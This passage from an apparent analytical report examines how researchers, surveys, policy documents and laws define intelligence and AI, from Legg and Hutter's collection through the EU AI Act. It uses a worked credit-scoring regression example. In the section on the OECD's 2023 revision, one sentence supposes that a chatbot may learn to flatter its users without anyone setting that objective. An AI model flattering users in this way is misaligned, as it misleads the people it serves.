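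Wang's position is strongest against people who share his purpose. Crosby and Shevlin accept that a definition should guide research and ask whether his picks out the right systems, so he has good answers for them about the bee and the composer. He is much less able to persuade Stone, who could agree with the whole definition and still not want the field to adopt it.

The commentaries cannot show how common any of these views is among AI researchers. Sutton and Legg both made achieving goals central to intelligence, but they are only two of the 110 people invited, and both have careers in reinforcement learning. Few commentators dismissed definitions altogether, but that view may be more common among researchers, because those who care least about definitions were the least likely to write about one.

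## Surveys of what people mean by intelligence

Twenty invited experts cannot show how common their views are, so researchers have also collected published definitions and surveyed hundreds of people at a time. Most of this work concerns the word "intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", so it is directly relevant to the quality a machine might have but only indirectly relevant to what belongs to the field of AI.

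### Legg and Hutter's collection

Legg and Hutter gathered definitions of intelligence over several years and published them in 2007 as *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. The list has 71 entries: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers. Because dictionaries often copy one another, Legg and Hutter tried to trace each entry to its original source. When an encyclopedia quoted a psychologist, they credited the psychologist. They also asked readers to email them any definitions missing from the list. In *Universal Intelligence*, they admitted that a complete survey was practically impossible because many definitions are buried in articles and books.

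A list like this records how definitions are worded but doesn't show how many people hold them. A definition that thousands of psychologists accept takes up one line, the same as one that only its author ever used.

Legg and Hutter picked out three recurring features from the entries. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment. It relates to how well the agent succeeds at some goal. It also depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

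Legg and Hutter gave no counts, and the definitions do not support all three features equally. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, one of which is Legg and Hutter's own, but in only two of the 35 by psychologists and none of the 18 from dictionaries and other groups. Three more psychologists mention an end, an objective or acting purposefully, and solving a problem is arguably a kind of goal. Even so, the emphasis on goals comes mainly from AI research. Forms of "adapt" and "adjust" are spread more evenly, appearing in roughly a quarter of the definitions in each group. The definitions from dictionaries and other groups emphasize learning most, and 12 of the 18 mention it by name. Legg and Hutter regard learning as implicit in their definition, since an agent that could not learn would fail in many environments.

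A few entries have none of the three features. For example, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, which involves no environment and no goal. Legg and Hutter could reasonably leave his definition out because they were looking for material for a working definition. But their summary is weaker evidence of what people mean by "intelligence", because they decided which similarities mattered.

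### The AGISI survey

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis ran a survey called "Defining (machine) Intelligence" under the name AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI), and reported preliminary results in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They thought that confusion about intelligence and the goal of AI was doing harm inside and outside the field, and they hoped the answers would help create a unified message for journalists, policymakers, investors and the public.

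Lewis began the invitation *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"* with a 2016 survey of AI teachers by Michael Wollowski, Peter Norvig and others, which had shown a stark difference of opinion about how to define AI. Anyone could take part, and Lewis asked readers to pass the invitation on to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested, joking that human bias excluded AIs. People could respond anonymously, but those who left their names could have their own definitions considered for a later paper.

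This is an easy way to reach many people, but nobody can tell what share of those who saw the invitation answered it. People who already cared about the subject were the most likely to answer, and those with a definition to promote had an extra reason to. The aim also assumed that a single message was possible and desirable. Stone wanted a field with many working definitions and would not have agreed.

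In slides for a 2022 keynote on AI in education, Monett compared the survey with two symposia at which psychologists had tried to define intelligence.

| | 1921 symposium | 1986 symposium | AGISI survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 25 | 567 |
| Fields | Educational psychology | Several branches of psychology | Computer science, engineering, biology, neuroscience, philosophy and others |
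| Countries | US and Europe | US and Europe | At least 57 |
| Definitions | 14 | 25 | 343 |
| Subject | Human intelligence | Mostly human intelligence | Human and machine intelligence, kept separate |

About 80% of the AGISI respondents worked in academia. Besides the 343 definitions, Monett lists 4,128 opinions, or about seven for each respondent.

The survey was far larger and more varied than the symposia, but the psychologists in the symposia could more easily reject the question. In 1921 Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly. By 1986 several participants doubted that there was one thing to define. Jacqueline Goodnow described intelligence as a judgement that people make about others rather than a quality of the individual. Someone who agrees with Goodnow and is asked to rate a list of definitions can only disagree with nearly all of them, and the totals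 would not distinguish that person from someone who wanted a better wording.

Among the definitions of machine intelligence, Wang's had the highest agreement, at 58.6%. Respondents saw his 2008 wording, which describes the essence of intelligence as "adapting to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources". According to Monett's slides, the most accepted definition in the whole survey was one of human intelligence, taken from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in 1997 with the signatures of 52 experts. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

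Respondents also commented on a sentence from the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which says that intelligence is mainly about rational action and that an intelligent agent ideally takes the best possible action. This is the plainest rational definition in the group, and it did less well than Wang's. Respondents may still have accepted rational standards, because a person could think that intelligence has to do with acting well but object to a phrase as demanding as "the best possible action". When Krafft and colleagues gave AI researchers example definitions of AI to choose from, 65% preferred rational ones, though that survey had different respondents and used different sentences.

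### What agreement with a sentence can show

If all 567 people rated Wang's sentence, about 332 agreed with it and 235 did not. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so the majority would be unlikely to be due to chance. But these respondents chose to take part, and the margin of error doesn't account for any bias that introduces.

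A majority is also far from a consensus, and more than two in five respondents did not agree with the definition that came first. That definition may not even be the favourite. Suppose that 100 people rate two definitions, A and B. Nineteen agree only with A, 15 agree only with B, 40 agree with both, and the rest agree with neither. A comes first, by 59 to 55. But if 30 of the 40 who agree with both prefer B, and everyone who agrees with at least one has to choose, B wins by 45 to 29. A survey therefore has to ask people to choose a definition to find out which one they would use, because ratings only show which ones they find acceptable.

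A statement's length also affects how much agreement it gets. Gottfredson's lists seven abilities and leaves the list open with the words "among other things". A logician who thinks intelligence is mainly abstract thought can agree with it, and so can a roboticist who thinks it is mainly learning from experience. Fifty-two experts had also already agreed to it. High agreement with such a statement shows that few people objected to anything in it, but not that they would agree on which cases count as intelligent. Deep Blue, for example, could plan and solve problems at chess but could not do most of the other things on the list, and the statement does not specify how many of the abilities are enough.

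Wang's sentence is shorter and makes a stronger claim, because it names the essence of intelligence and so implies that other things are secondary. Agreement with it is therefore more informative than equal agreement with a list. But respondents who agreed with the part about adaptation may have paid little attention to the part about insufficient resources. The sentence also left out Wang's explanation that the system must be finite, work in real time and be open to any task. Chen read "adaptation" broadly enough to include tardigrades, and some of the 332 may have done the same. The 2008 wording also lacks the phrase "information-processing system", which in the later version excludes cases such as sand taking the shape of a bucket.

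The commentaries on Wang's paper show that people can give a definition the same rating while holding quite different views of it. Thórisson wanted to amend the definition and Stone accepted it only as one among several, but both might have ticked "agree".

Monett and Lewis later edited that issue with Thórisson. The survey came first, so the issue cannot have influenced the ratings. But the issue gave the winning definition a hundred pages of discussion that the other definitions in the survey did not get, which is a reason not to count that definition's later prominence as further evidence of support.

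### Bias or disagreement?

In *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding*, Monett, Hoge and Lewis (2019) investigated why respondents disagreed by examining their written comments. They concluded that cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement, were getting in the way of agreement. Monett later illustrated the finding with Russell and Norvig's sentence about rational action.

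Bias probably plays some part. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one theory is likely to notice the faults of its rivals first, and a famous name can make a weak sentence look better. Comments can hint at such bias, and a study that collects these hints is useful to anyone designing the next survey. But comments alone cannot show that bias undermines consensus.

To call a judgement biased, one needs some idea of what an unbiased judgement would be. The Blue and Brown cabs problem has a correct answer, so a juror who gives a different one is wrong whatever the reasons. Nobody has an equivalent answer for a working definition, so someone who objects that no real agent can take "the best possible action" may be prejudiced against rational definitions or may have a good point. Russell himself made the same point, arguing that it makes no sense to demand perfect action from a limited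 machine.

Respondents may also have wanted definitions for different purposes. A neuroscientist needs one that fits animals, an engineer needs a goal to build towards, and a teacher needs something that students will remember. They may also differ in values, such as whether a definition should count social skill or only what an exam can measure. People with different purposes can rate the same definition differently without any of them being wrong, and a reader who sees only a line or two of comment will find it hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from different purposes or from an error.

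Even if many comments were biased, removing the bias might not produce agreement. Wang, on one side, and Legg and Hutter, on the other, have studied each other's definitions in detail and still disagree about resource limits. Their reasons are clear enough to explain the disagreement without assuming bias.

To separate the explanations better, researchers could show the same definition to two randomly chosen groups, with a famous author's name attached for only one group. If the ratings differed, the name would be the cause. They could vary the order of the definitions in the same way. Comments cannot separate the explanations, partly because people often think of reasons for a judgement after they have made it. The study by Monett and colleagues therefore gives reason to suspect bias, but does not show how much of the disagreement it explains.

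### Criteria instead of sentences

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) gave respondents a checklist of ten criteria for intelligence, each with a short explanation. They thought more than 70 definitions were too many to show anyone, so they drew the criteria from recurring ideas in Legg and Hutter's collection and some later literature. Respondents ticked the criteria that were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", and then the ones they thought current systems based on large language models, such as ChatGPT, lacked.

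Højer and colleagues advertised the survey on social media, on seven mailing lists and among their own contacts. Heinrich (2024) wrote in *Survey*, a message to one of the lists, that it would take five to ten minutes and that researchers often talk past each other because papers rarely specify what "intelligence" means. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 people completed the survey. Most were academics working in north-western Europe or North America, and the largest groups came from language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. Another 86 people started without finishing, many of them stopping after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence. They may be right, but people abandon online questionnaires for many reasons.

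| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current language-model systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
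| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

The questionnaire also had three criteria that respondents could interpret for themselves. Language understanding got 57%, creativity 56% and consciousness 35%. Højer and colleagues left these out of their main analysis because the terms had no clear definition.

They conclude that more than 80% of researchers agree on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as the core of intelligence. More than 80% did choose each criterion, but fewer may have chosen all three. About 14% left out generalization, 17% adaptability and 17% reasoning. The share who chose all three is therefore between about 52%, if nobody left out more than one, and 83%, if the omissions overlapped as much as possible.

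Respondents could also choose as many of the ten criteria as they liked, and on average they chose between six and seven. They had to judge only which criteria were "relevant", which is a weaker standard than which ones a system must have. A person may think planning is relevant to intelligence and still consider a creature intelligent if it never plans. A checklist therefore has some of the same weakness as Gottfredson's long statement, although researchers can at least see which items people skipped.

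Two of the three leading criteria, adaptability and generalization, may be the same. The questionnaire defined adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, and generalization as successfully handling new types of data and situations. It is hard to think of a system that has one without the other. Højer and colleagues measured how often people who ticked one criterion also ticked another, using a coefficient that is 0 when the two choices are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. The coefficient for adaptability and generalization was 0.45, the highest of any pair. Reasoning was not strongly linked to either, so the respondents seem to have had two main ideas of intelligence, coping with what is new and drawing inferences.

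Researchers from different fields, career stages and types of employer chose much the same criteria, with small exceptions. Postdocs chose embodiment less often than others, and students chose interaction with an environment less often. Some fields had only a handful of respondents, so the survey could easily have missed real differences. Still, it is mildly reassuring that linguists and neuroscientists did not appear to use the word in plainly different ways. Respondents were less confident that their peers agreed with them. Only about 45% thought that most, or at least more than half, of their peers would share their notion of intelligence, and 35% did not know.

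Only 55% of respondents selected goal achievement, although Legg and Hutter, Sutton, and McCarthy all built their definitions around it. The questionnaire explained goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks, which describes a narrow program like Deep Blue. A person who agreed with Legg and Hutter about achieving goals in many environments might well have left the box empty. The respondents' apparent agreement with Wang, who makes adaptation central and leaves success out, may therefore reflect the wording. None of the criteria mentions limited knowledge or resources, which are the other half of Wang's definition.

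Some respondents did not want to choose any criteria. One wrote that the notion of intelligence originated in eugenics and racism, and that ranking people by it is abhorrent. This person could not find a way to select nothing and ticked some boxes "under duress", so the totals count at least this respondent as a supporter of several criteria. Another thought intelligence was not a useful concept for people, animals or machines. Their objection resembles Goodnow's in 1986.

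### Whether language models qualify

Højer and colleagues' questionnaire also asked people to apply the word "intelligent" to particular cases, whereas the AGISI survey asked only for ratings of sentences. Of the respondents, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and only 3% agreed strongly. For future systems built on similar technology, 40% agreed.

The criteria help to explain the answer. More than half of the respondents thought these systems lacked reasoning, generalization and adaptability, the three criteria that most of them considered relevant. But the right-hand column of the table needs careful reading, because respondents who left a box blank did not necessarily think the system had that ability. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% of respondents did not list embodiment as lacking. Perhaps they took "lacking" to mean missing something it ought to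 have, or skipped what seemed too obvious to mention. Only 36% listed language understanding as lacking. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change of opinion since 2022, when another survey found researchers evenly split over whether text-only models could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The change may be real, but respondents to the earlier survey were asked to take a position, while those in the later one could leave a box blank.

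Højer and colleagues also asked respondents which creatures and machines on a list were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose human adults. More people chose cats, and even ants, than any kind of machine, and chatbots based on language models came between ants and amoebas. This order reflects how many respondents were willing to call each thing intelligent, not how intelligent they thought it was. It is hard to explain by a standard of success at difficult tasks, since an ant would not do well against ChatGPT. Many respondents evidently wanted something else, perhaps emotions, self-awareness or being alive, which several mentioned in their comments. One respondent stated a human standard more openly than most textbooks do, writing that intelligence is a spectrum centred on human beings and that a thing is easier to place on it the more it behaves as people do.

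Opinions on whether language models are intelligent differed by career stage, although opinions on the criteria for intelligence had not. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs called the models intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers did not. People whose main field was AI were among the most sceptical, with 73% disagreeing that the models were intelligent, as did 86% of computational linguists. Since the groups had chosen similar criteria, they presumably disagreed about whether the models met them. They may also have differed on how fully a system had to meet each criterion, which the yes-or-no boxes could not measure.

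Respondents gave these answers in late 2024 and early 2025, with the ChatGPT of that time in mind. Asked which tests measure intelligence, 62% said that no such test existed yet, and 37% chose tests of generalization, the most popular existing kind. Højer and colleagues give François Chollet's ARC challenge as an example. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series. Some of those who thought language models could not generalize would probably answer differently now, but others would not, because their objections concerned consciousness or life. The 29% should therefore not be quoted as what researchers think today. The choice of criteria has probably aged better, since it did not depend on what any particular system could do.

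Only 16.2% of respondents gave building intelligent technology as one of their research goals, compared with 72.5% for adding to scientific knowledge and 58.1% for making something useful. The low figure fits Sweeney's finding that researchers build something other than what outsiders expect, but it does not measure how many respondents work on AI. The option referred to technology that would meet the respondent's own notion of intelligence, so a person who makes image classifiers and does not consider them intelligent had no reason to choose it. Højer and colleagues suspect that the figure may even be too high, because people interested in intelligence were more likely to answer.

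The 48 or so people who chose this goal were also more likely to call language models intelligent. They may have been too generous to the kind of system they wanted to build, or they may have started with an easier standard, which made the goal seem worth pursuing. The survey cannot show which came first.

### How far the results agree

Adaptation recurs most clearly. It is one of the features that Legg and Hutter drew from their collection of definitions, and it is half of the machine definition that came first in the AGISI survey. More than four fifths of Højer and colleagues' respondents selected it as a criterion. Learning is nearly as widespread: it dominates the dictionary definitions, appears twice in Gottfredson's statement, and got 79% in the 2025 survey under the name "knowledge acquisition".

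These results are less independent than they look because Højer and colleagues began with Legg and Hutter's collection, which already contained Gottfredson's statement and an earlier version of Wang's definition. They also cite the collection as a source for adaptability. If Legg and Hutter had overlooked an idea, the checklist could easily have missed it too, and respondents would have had little chance to vote for it. Only 35 of the 303 respondents wrote in their own criteria.

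The same collection has also produced two different summaries. Legg and Hutter found that success at goals was one of its main features. Højer and colleagues say the definitions emphasize that intelligence belongs to agents in an environment and involves adapting to novel situations, and they treat goals as one of many other ideas. The definitions do not settle how much weight each idea deserves, so careful readers can summarize them differently, and readers who already have a theory will tend to find support for it in the collection.

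The surveys do little to settle whether the standard should be human or rational. Coping with new situations could be judged either by comparison with people or by results. The 2025 checklist did not include resembling humans as a criterion, so support for a human standard appears only in the comments and in the odd ranking of ants and chatbots. The AGISI survey included an openly rational definition, but many people who favour rational standards would reject its wording.

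The only evidence of support for Wang's resource condition comes from the AGISI survey, which combined it with the more popular idea of adaptation. A future survey could separate the two by asking people to rate each half of the definition, and then to judge cases that meet only one, such as a machine that adapts perfectly because it has unlimited time and memory. Researchers have continued to collect definitions, including definitions of AI itself. *Defining Artificial Intelligence!* (Samuel, 2026) describes a project that gathers definitions of AI from more than 100 scholars and practitioners around the world.

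## Researchers, policy documents and laws compared

Monett and Lewis, and later Højer and colleagues, asked people what they mean by intelligence. Krafft and colleagues asked what counts as AI, and compared researchers' answers with the definitions in policy documents. Three members of Krafft's team had earlier studied how the city of Seattle regulates surveillance technology. They found that city employees did not regard licence-plate readers as AI, or the software that police use to compare a suspect's picture with jail booking photos, although both recognize patterns in images. Officials who do not think a product is AI are unlikely to apply an AI law to it.

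### Two surveys and forty documents

Krafft and colleagues ran two online surveys in May and July 2019 and advertised them on international and university mailing lists. They kept only the answers of people who called themselves AI researchers or had published at one of five major AI conferences, which left 98 people in the first survey and 86 in the second. People in the first survey saw pictures and short descriptions of six technologies and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each was based on AI.

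| Technology | Researchers who at least somewhat agreed that it was AI |
|---|---|
| Siri | 93% |
| Licence-plate readers | 80% |
| Booking-photo comparison software | 74% |
| Roomba | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

The descriptions may have influenced the ratings. The Siri description mentioned that the software adapts to each user's language and preferences, while much of the Roomba description was about its sensors, wheels and brush.

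Respondents could also write their own definition of AI, and 18 did. Two members of the team sorted these definitions into Russell and Norvig's four types and classed 72% as rational. The second survey tested the same point more directly by asking respondents to choose the best of four definitions, one of each type, and 65% chose a rational one. Asked which type was most important for characterizing AI, 66% chose a rational type. The team repeated both surveys with people reached through social media and their own contacts (108 for the first and 44 for the second) and reported similar results.

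The policy documents came from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit research organization. Of the 83 documents in the inventory, Krafft and colleagues analysed the 40 that were in English and had artificial intelligence in the title. Governments, companies and campaign groups wrote them. Fifteen of the 40 (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the others, 57% of the definitions were human-based. A committee of the British House of Commons, for example, described AI as software that simulates "elements of human behaviour" such as learning and reasoning.

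### How firm the contrast is

The written definitions are weak evidence because there were only 18. Thirteen were rational, and if their authors were a random sample of AI researchers, the share among all AI researchers could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%. The two coders also agreed at first on only ten of the 18 (56%), and reached agreement on the rest afterwards. Two people choosing at random among four types would agree 25% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have been only about whether a definition concerned thought or behaviour, which does not affect whether it is rational, but the paper does not report how many.

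Three coders classified the policy documents, and at least two of them agreed in 95% of cases. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because at least two of three people choosing at random among four types would agree 62.5% of the time. The 15 documents without a definition were also presumably easy to classify.

To check their own judgement, Krafft and colleagues also counted the definitions that contained the word "human". It appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. But a definition can contain the word without comparing machines to people. The definition they recommend, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "human-defined objectives". It would count as human-based if judged by that word alone, though they praise it for describing what systems do.

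The second survey is the best evidence about researchers, because nobody had to interpret the answers. With 86 respondents, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so rational definitions would still have a majority at the low end of that range, although these respondents were also volunteers. The majority for human-based definitions in the documents is less secure. If each of the 25 documents that define AI gave one definition, about 14 of the definitions were human-based, and reclassifying two of them would have removed the majority.

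Some of the human-based definitions also set no human standard of success. The team's example of a definition based on human behaviour is the Alan Turing Institute's, which describes AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. Like Kurzweil's definition, it uses people only to identify the tasks.

The audience may explain part of the difference, since the researchers were answering a survey by fellow academics, while the documents were meant for politicians and the public. A researcher asked to explain AI to a minister might also begin by comparing it with people. Some of the organizations behind the documents, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, employ many AI researchers. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that researchers in 2019 leaned towards rational definitions, but weaker evidence that policymakers thought about AI differently.

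### Do human-based definitions draw attention to the future?

Krafft and colleagues argue that human-based definitions apply best to hypothetical future technologies, so people who rely on these definitions may worry too much about future technologies and neglect systems already in use. Their concern is based partly on a British survey by Stephen Cave and colleagues, in which 155 of the 622 people who described AI equated it with robots. Someone who pictures AI as a robot may fear armed machines and overlook a biased algorithm.

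The evidence in the study bears only indirectly on this argument. In the first survey, 83% of researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI research and development, 82% agreed that economic inequality was, and 42% agreed that threats to humanity's existence were. Many connected discrimination with Siri and booking-photo software. These answers show that researchers associate existing technologies with present harms, but they do not show that a definition affects what anyone pays attention to. The team did not record what harms each policy document discussed. It also could not check whether researchers who preferred human-based definitions worried more about the future, because the questions about harms were in the first survey and the choice between definitions was in the second.

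They also collected a small sample from Twitter to confirm that the public cared about these issues. Of 172 messages about AI, eight were about threats to humanity's existence, six about economic inequality, and seven about discrimination or oppression. These counts are tiny, but they don't suggest that concerns about the distant future were crowding out other concerns.

A better test would sort the 40 documents by type of definition and measure how much of each document concerns systems already in use. Even if the documents with human-based definitions discussed such systems less, their focus might have led to the definition rather than the reverse, since an author who cares most about future machines has a reason to choose a definition that describes them. The test should also include reports on "algorithms" or "automated decisions", which a search for AI in the title would tend to miss.

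The argument also relies on human-based definitions fitting existing systems badly, and whether they do depends on the definition and the date. Reading a licence plate takes some intelligence when a person does it, so the Turing Institute's definition covers a plate reader. Some of the most widely used AI systems are now chatbots, which come much closer to a human standard of conversation than anything on sale in 2019 did, so a definition based on resemblance to people no longer describes mainly future systems.

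### A statute that accepts several answers

In 2018 the US Congress wrote both human and rational standards into law. Section 238 of the defence authorization act for the 2019 fiscal year deals with the Defense Department's own work on AI, and Congress listed five things that the term "artificial intelligence" includes:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that can learn from experience and improve with data;
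- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to "think or act like a human", including cognitive architectures and neural networks;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- a system designed to "act rationally", including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by such means as perception, planning and reasoning.

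Three of Russell and Norvig's four types appear here almost in the textbook's own words; only thinking rationally is missing. The textbook treats the types as rival definitions, but Congress counted a system as AI if it met any one of the three. In one of the documents that Krafft and colleagues analysed, the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, defined AI by listing all four.

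A list like this leaves out very little. Deep Blue probably qualifies because chess takes planning, and neural networks qualify because the list names them, whether or not they resemble human thought. Even a thermostat might qualify, since it works without supervision in weather that nobody can fully predict. This breadth does little harm in a law that organizes a government department's own research, but if a law imposed duties on companies, thermostat makers would want to know whether it applied to them.

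### From the OECD to the AI Act

The OECD's 2019 definition has had more influence. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that can, "for a given set of human-defined ...", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Krafft and colleagues recommended it because it covers technologies already in use, non-specialists can understand it, and officials can apply it. They also liked its emphasis on the goals belonging to people, not to the machine.

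Congress put nearly the same sentence into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The Act also describes such systems as perceiving environments, turning what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and using the models to formulate options. A January 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) takes its definition of AI from this Act.

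The OECD's definition resembles a rational one because it refers to objectives and outputs and makes no comparison with people, but it leaves out the rational standard, which for Russell and Norvig is that an intelligent agent does the right thing. A system can meet the OECD's definition and still make terrible recommendations. A law needs to cover such systems, because a hiring program that judges applicants badly deserves at least as much scrutiny as one that judges them well. The preference for human-based definitions that Krafft and colleagues found in policy documents therefore did not carry over into the main laws that followed, which define AI by what a system does, regardless of how well it does it.

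OECD members approved a revised definition in November 2023, and the European Union adapted it for Article 3(1) of the AI Act. The table compares the OECD's two versions with the European one.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As in OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As in OECD 2023 |
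| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same plus content, as examples | As in OECD 2023 |
| Effect | influences real or virtual environments | "can influence" physical or virtual environments | As in OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | varies, in a separate sentence | varies, in a separate sentence | varies, within the definition |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | not mentioned | varies | "may exhibit" it |

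Stuart Russell, whom Karathanasis quotes on the website AI Regulation, explained that the word "content" makes clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, video or images. Russell regards content as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so in his view the word is technically redundant.

The revision dropped the phrase "human-defined", which Krafft and colleagues had valued. The definition now fits trained systems better. A chatbot, for example, may learn to flatter its users although nobody set flattery as an objective. But the wording no longer reminds readers that people are responsible for what a system pursues.

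The requirement to infer matters most for simple software. Suppose a shop's spreadsheet displays "order more" whenever fewer than 20 boxes are left. The spreadsheet is a machine-based system that makes recommendations for an objective set by a person, so it meets the main sentence of the 2019 definition. Under the newer wording, it qualifies only if it infers how to generate its recommendation.

### Three systems and seven elements

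Three systems show how the seven elements of the European definition work. The first is a spreadsheet formula. A bank manager believes, from experience, that a borrower will cost the bank $1,000 plus another $2,500 for each missed payment in the past, and types this in:

expected loss = 1 + 2.5 × missed payments (in thousands of dollars)

The second is a linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of data. Suppose that three past borrowers with one, two and three missed payments cost the bank $4,000, $5,000 and $9,000. For a line a + b × missed payments, the program chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The average number of missed payments is 2 and the average loss is 6, so

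b = [(1 − 2)(4 − 6) + (2 − 2)(5 − 6) + (3 − 2)(9 − 6)] / [(1 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² + (3 − 2)²] = 5/2 = 2.5

a = 6 − 2.5 × 2 = 1

This is the manager's formula again. The third system is a chatbot based on a language model, which answers customers' questions about loans.

| Element of Article 3(1) | Manager's formula | Fitted regression | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some level of autonomy | Arguably | Probably | Yes |
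| May adapt after deployment | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Outputs such as predictions or content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can influence an environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the elements exclude almost nothing. The European Commission interprets "machine-based" broadly enough to include quantum computers and even living tissue that computes. Autonomy requires only some independence from human involvement. A system can have this even if a person types in every input, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. It is unclear whether the manager's formula meets this requirement, because the manager specified the rule but not the answer for each applicant. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026), Villalobos-Quesada asks which software would fail it, since nearly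 all software does something automatically.

Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed after training can therefore still qualify as AI under the Act, but not under Wang's definition, which treats the ability to keep learning as the essence of intelligence.

The remaining criterion is inference. The legislators explained in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people. The Commission lists ordinary spreadsheet software under basic data processing, which is outside the definition, so the manager's formula is not AI. The chatbot clearly is AI, since the Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning and names GPT technology as a source of "content".

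The manager's formula and the regression give the same answer for every applicant, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them. The Commission explains that "infers how to generate outputs" covers building a system as well as using it. Any legal difference between these two systems therefore comes from the origin of the numbers 1 and 2.5. Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it, while the European definition can depend on an earlier step, how people built the system.

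Regulators have some reason to care about programs that use data on past loans, because the data may reflect past discrimination and the programs can reproduce it without anyone noticing. But a manager's rule of thumb can be just as unfair, and it harms a rejected applicant just as much.

A system that follows human-written rules can still meet the definition. The Commission includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose programmers encoded doctors' knowledge as facts and rules. These systems combine the rules to draw conclusions, which counts as reasoning from encoded knowledge. If the bank manager wrote fifty rules about income, employment and debts, and a program combined them to reach a decision, the program might count as an AI system. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how much combining is enough.

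### Whether a regression is AI

Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments, also about regression, had delayed the guidelines. They disagreed over logistic regression, a relative of linear regression that lenders widely use for credit scoring. Logistic regression also calculates a weighted sum, z, but turns it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The guidelines appeared the day after Bertuzzi's report, on February 6, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its 'guidelines' for defining 'artificial intelligence systems'*. The Commission formally adopted them that July.

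In the adopted text, the Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This can be read as excluding either regression itself or only software that helps such calculations run faster. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organization, took the second reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) and concluded that the definition covers a logistic regression used to make decisions about people. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission probably did not mean to exclude regression itself.

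The Commission's examples support them. One is a weather simulation in which machine learning replaces slow calculations about clouds. The Commission distinguishes speeding up computation in this way from adjusting a system's "decision making models", and the bank's regression is the model that makes the decision. The purpose of the Act also supports them, since the legislators listed judging people's creditworthiness among the high-risk uses, and excluding regression would exempt many of the tools lenders use for it.

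Other parts of the guidelines point in the opposite direction. The Commission writes that the models in question can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. ICCL objects that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. The objection is a good one, because the Commission's reasoning turns the AI effect into a legal test, under which today's chatbots could eventually stop counting as AI without changing. Regression is about two centuries old, but lenders can still use it to deny someone a loan.

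The Commission also excludes a system from the definition if a basic statistical rule, such as always predicting last week's average temperature, could perform as well. Taken literally, this would exempt an elaborate neural network that predicts no better than the average. The legislators had sensibly defined AI without regard to how well it works, but the Commission's guidelines make success a condition again.

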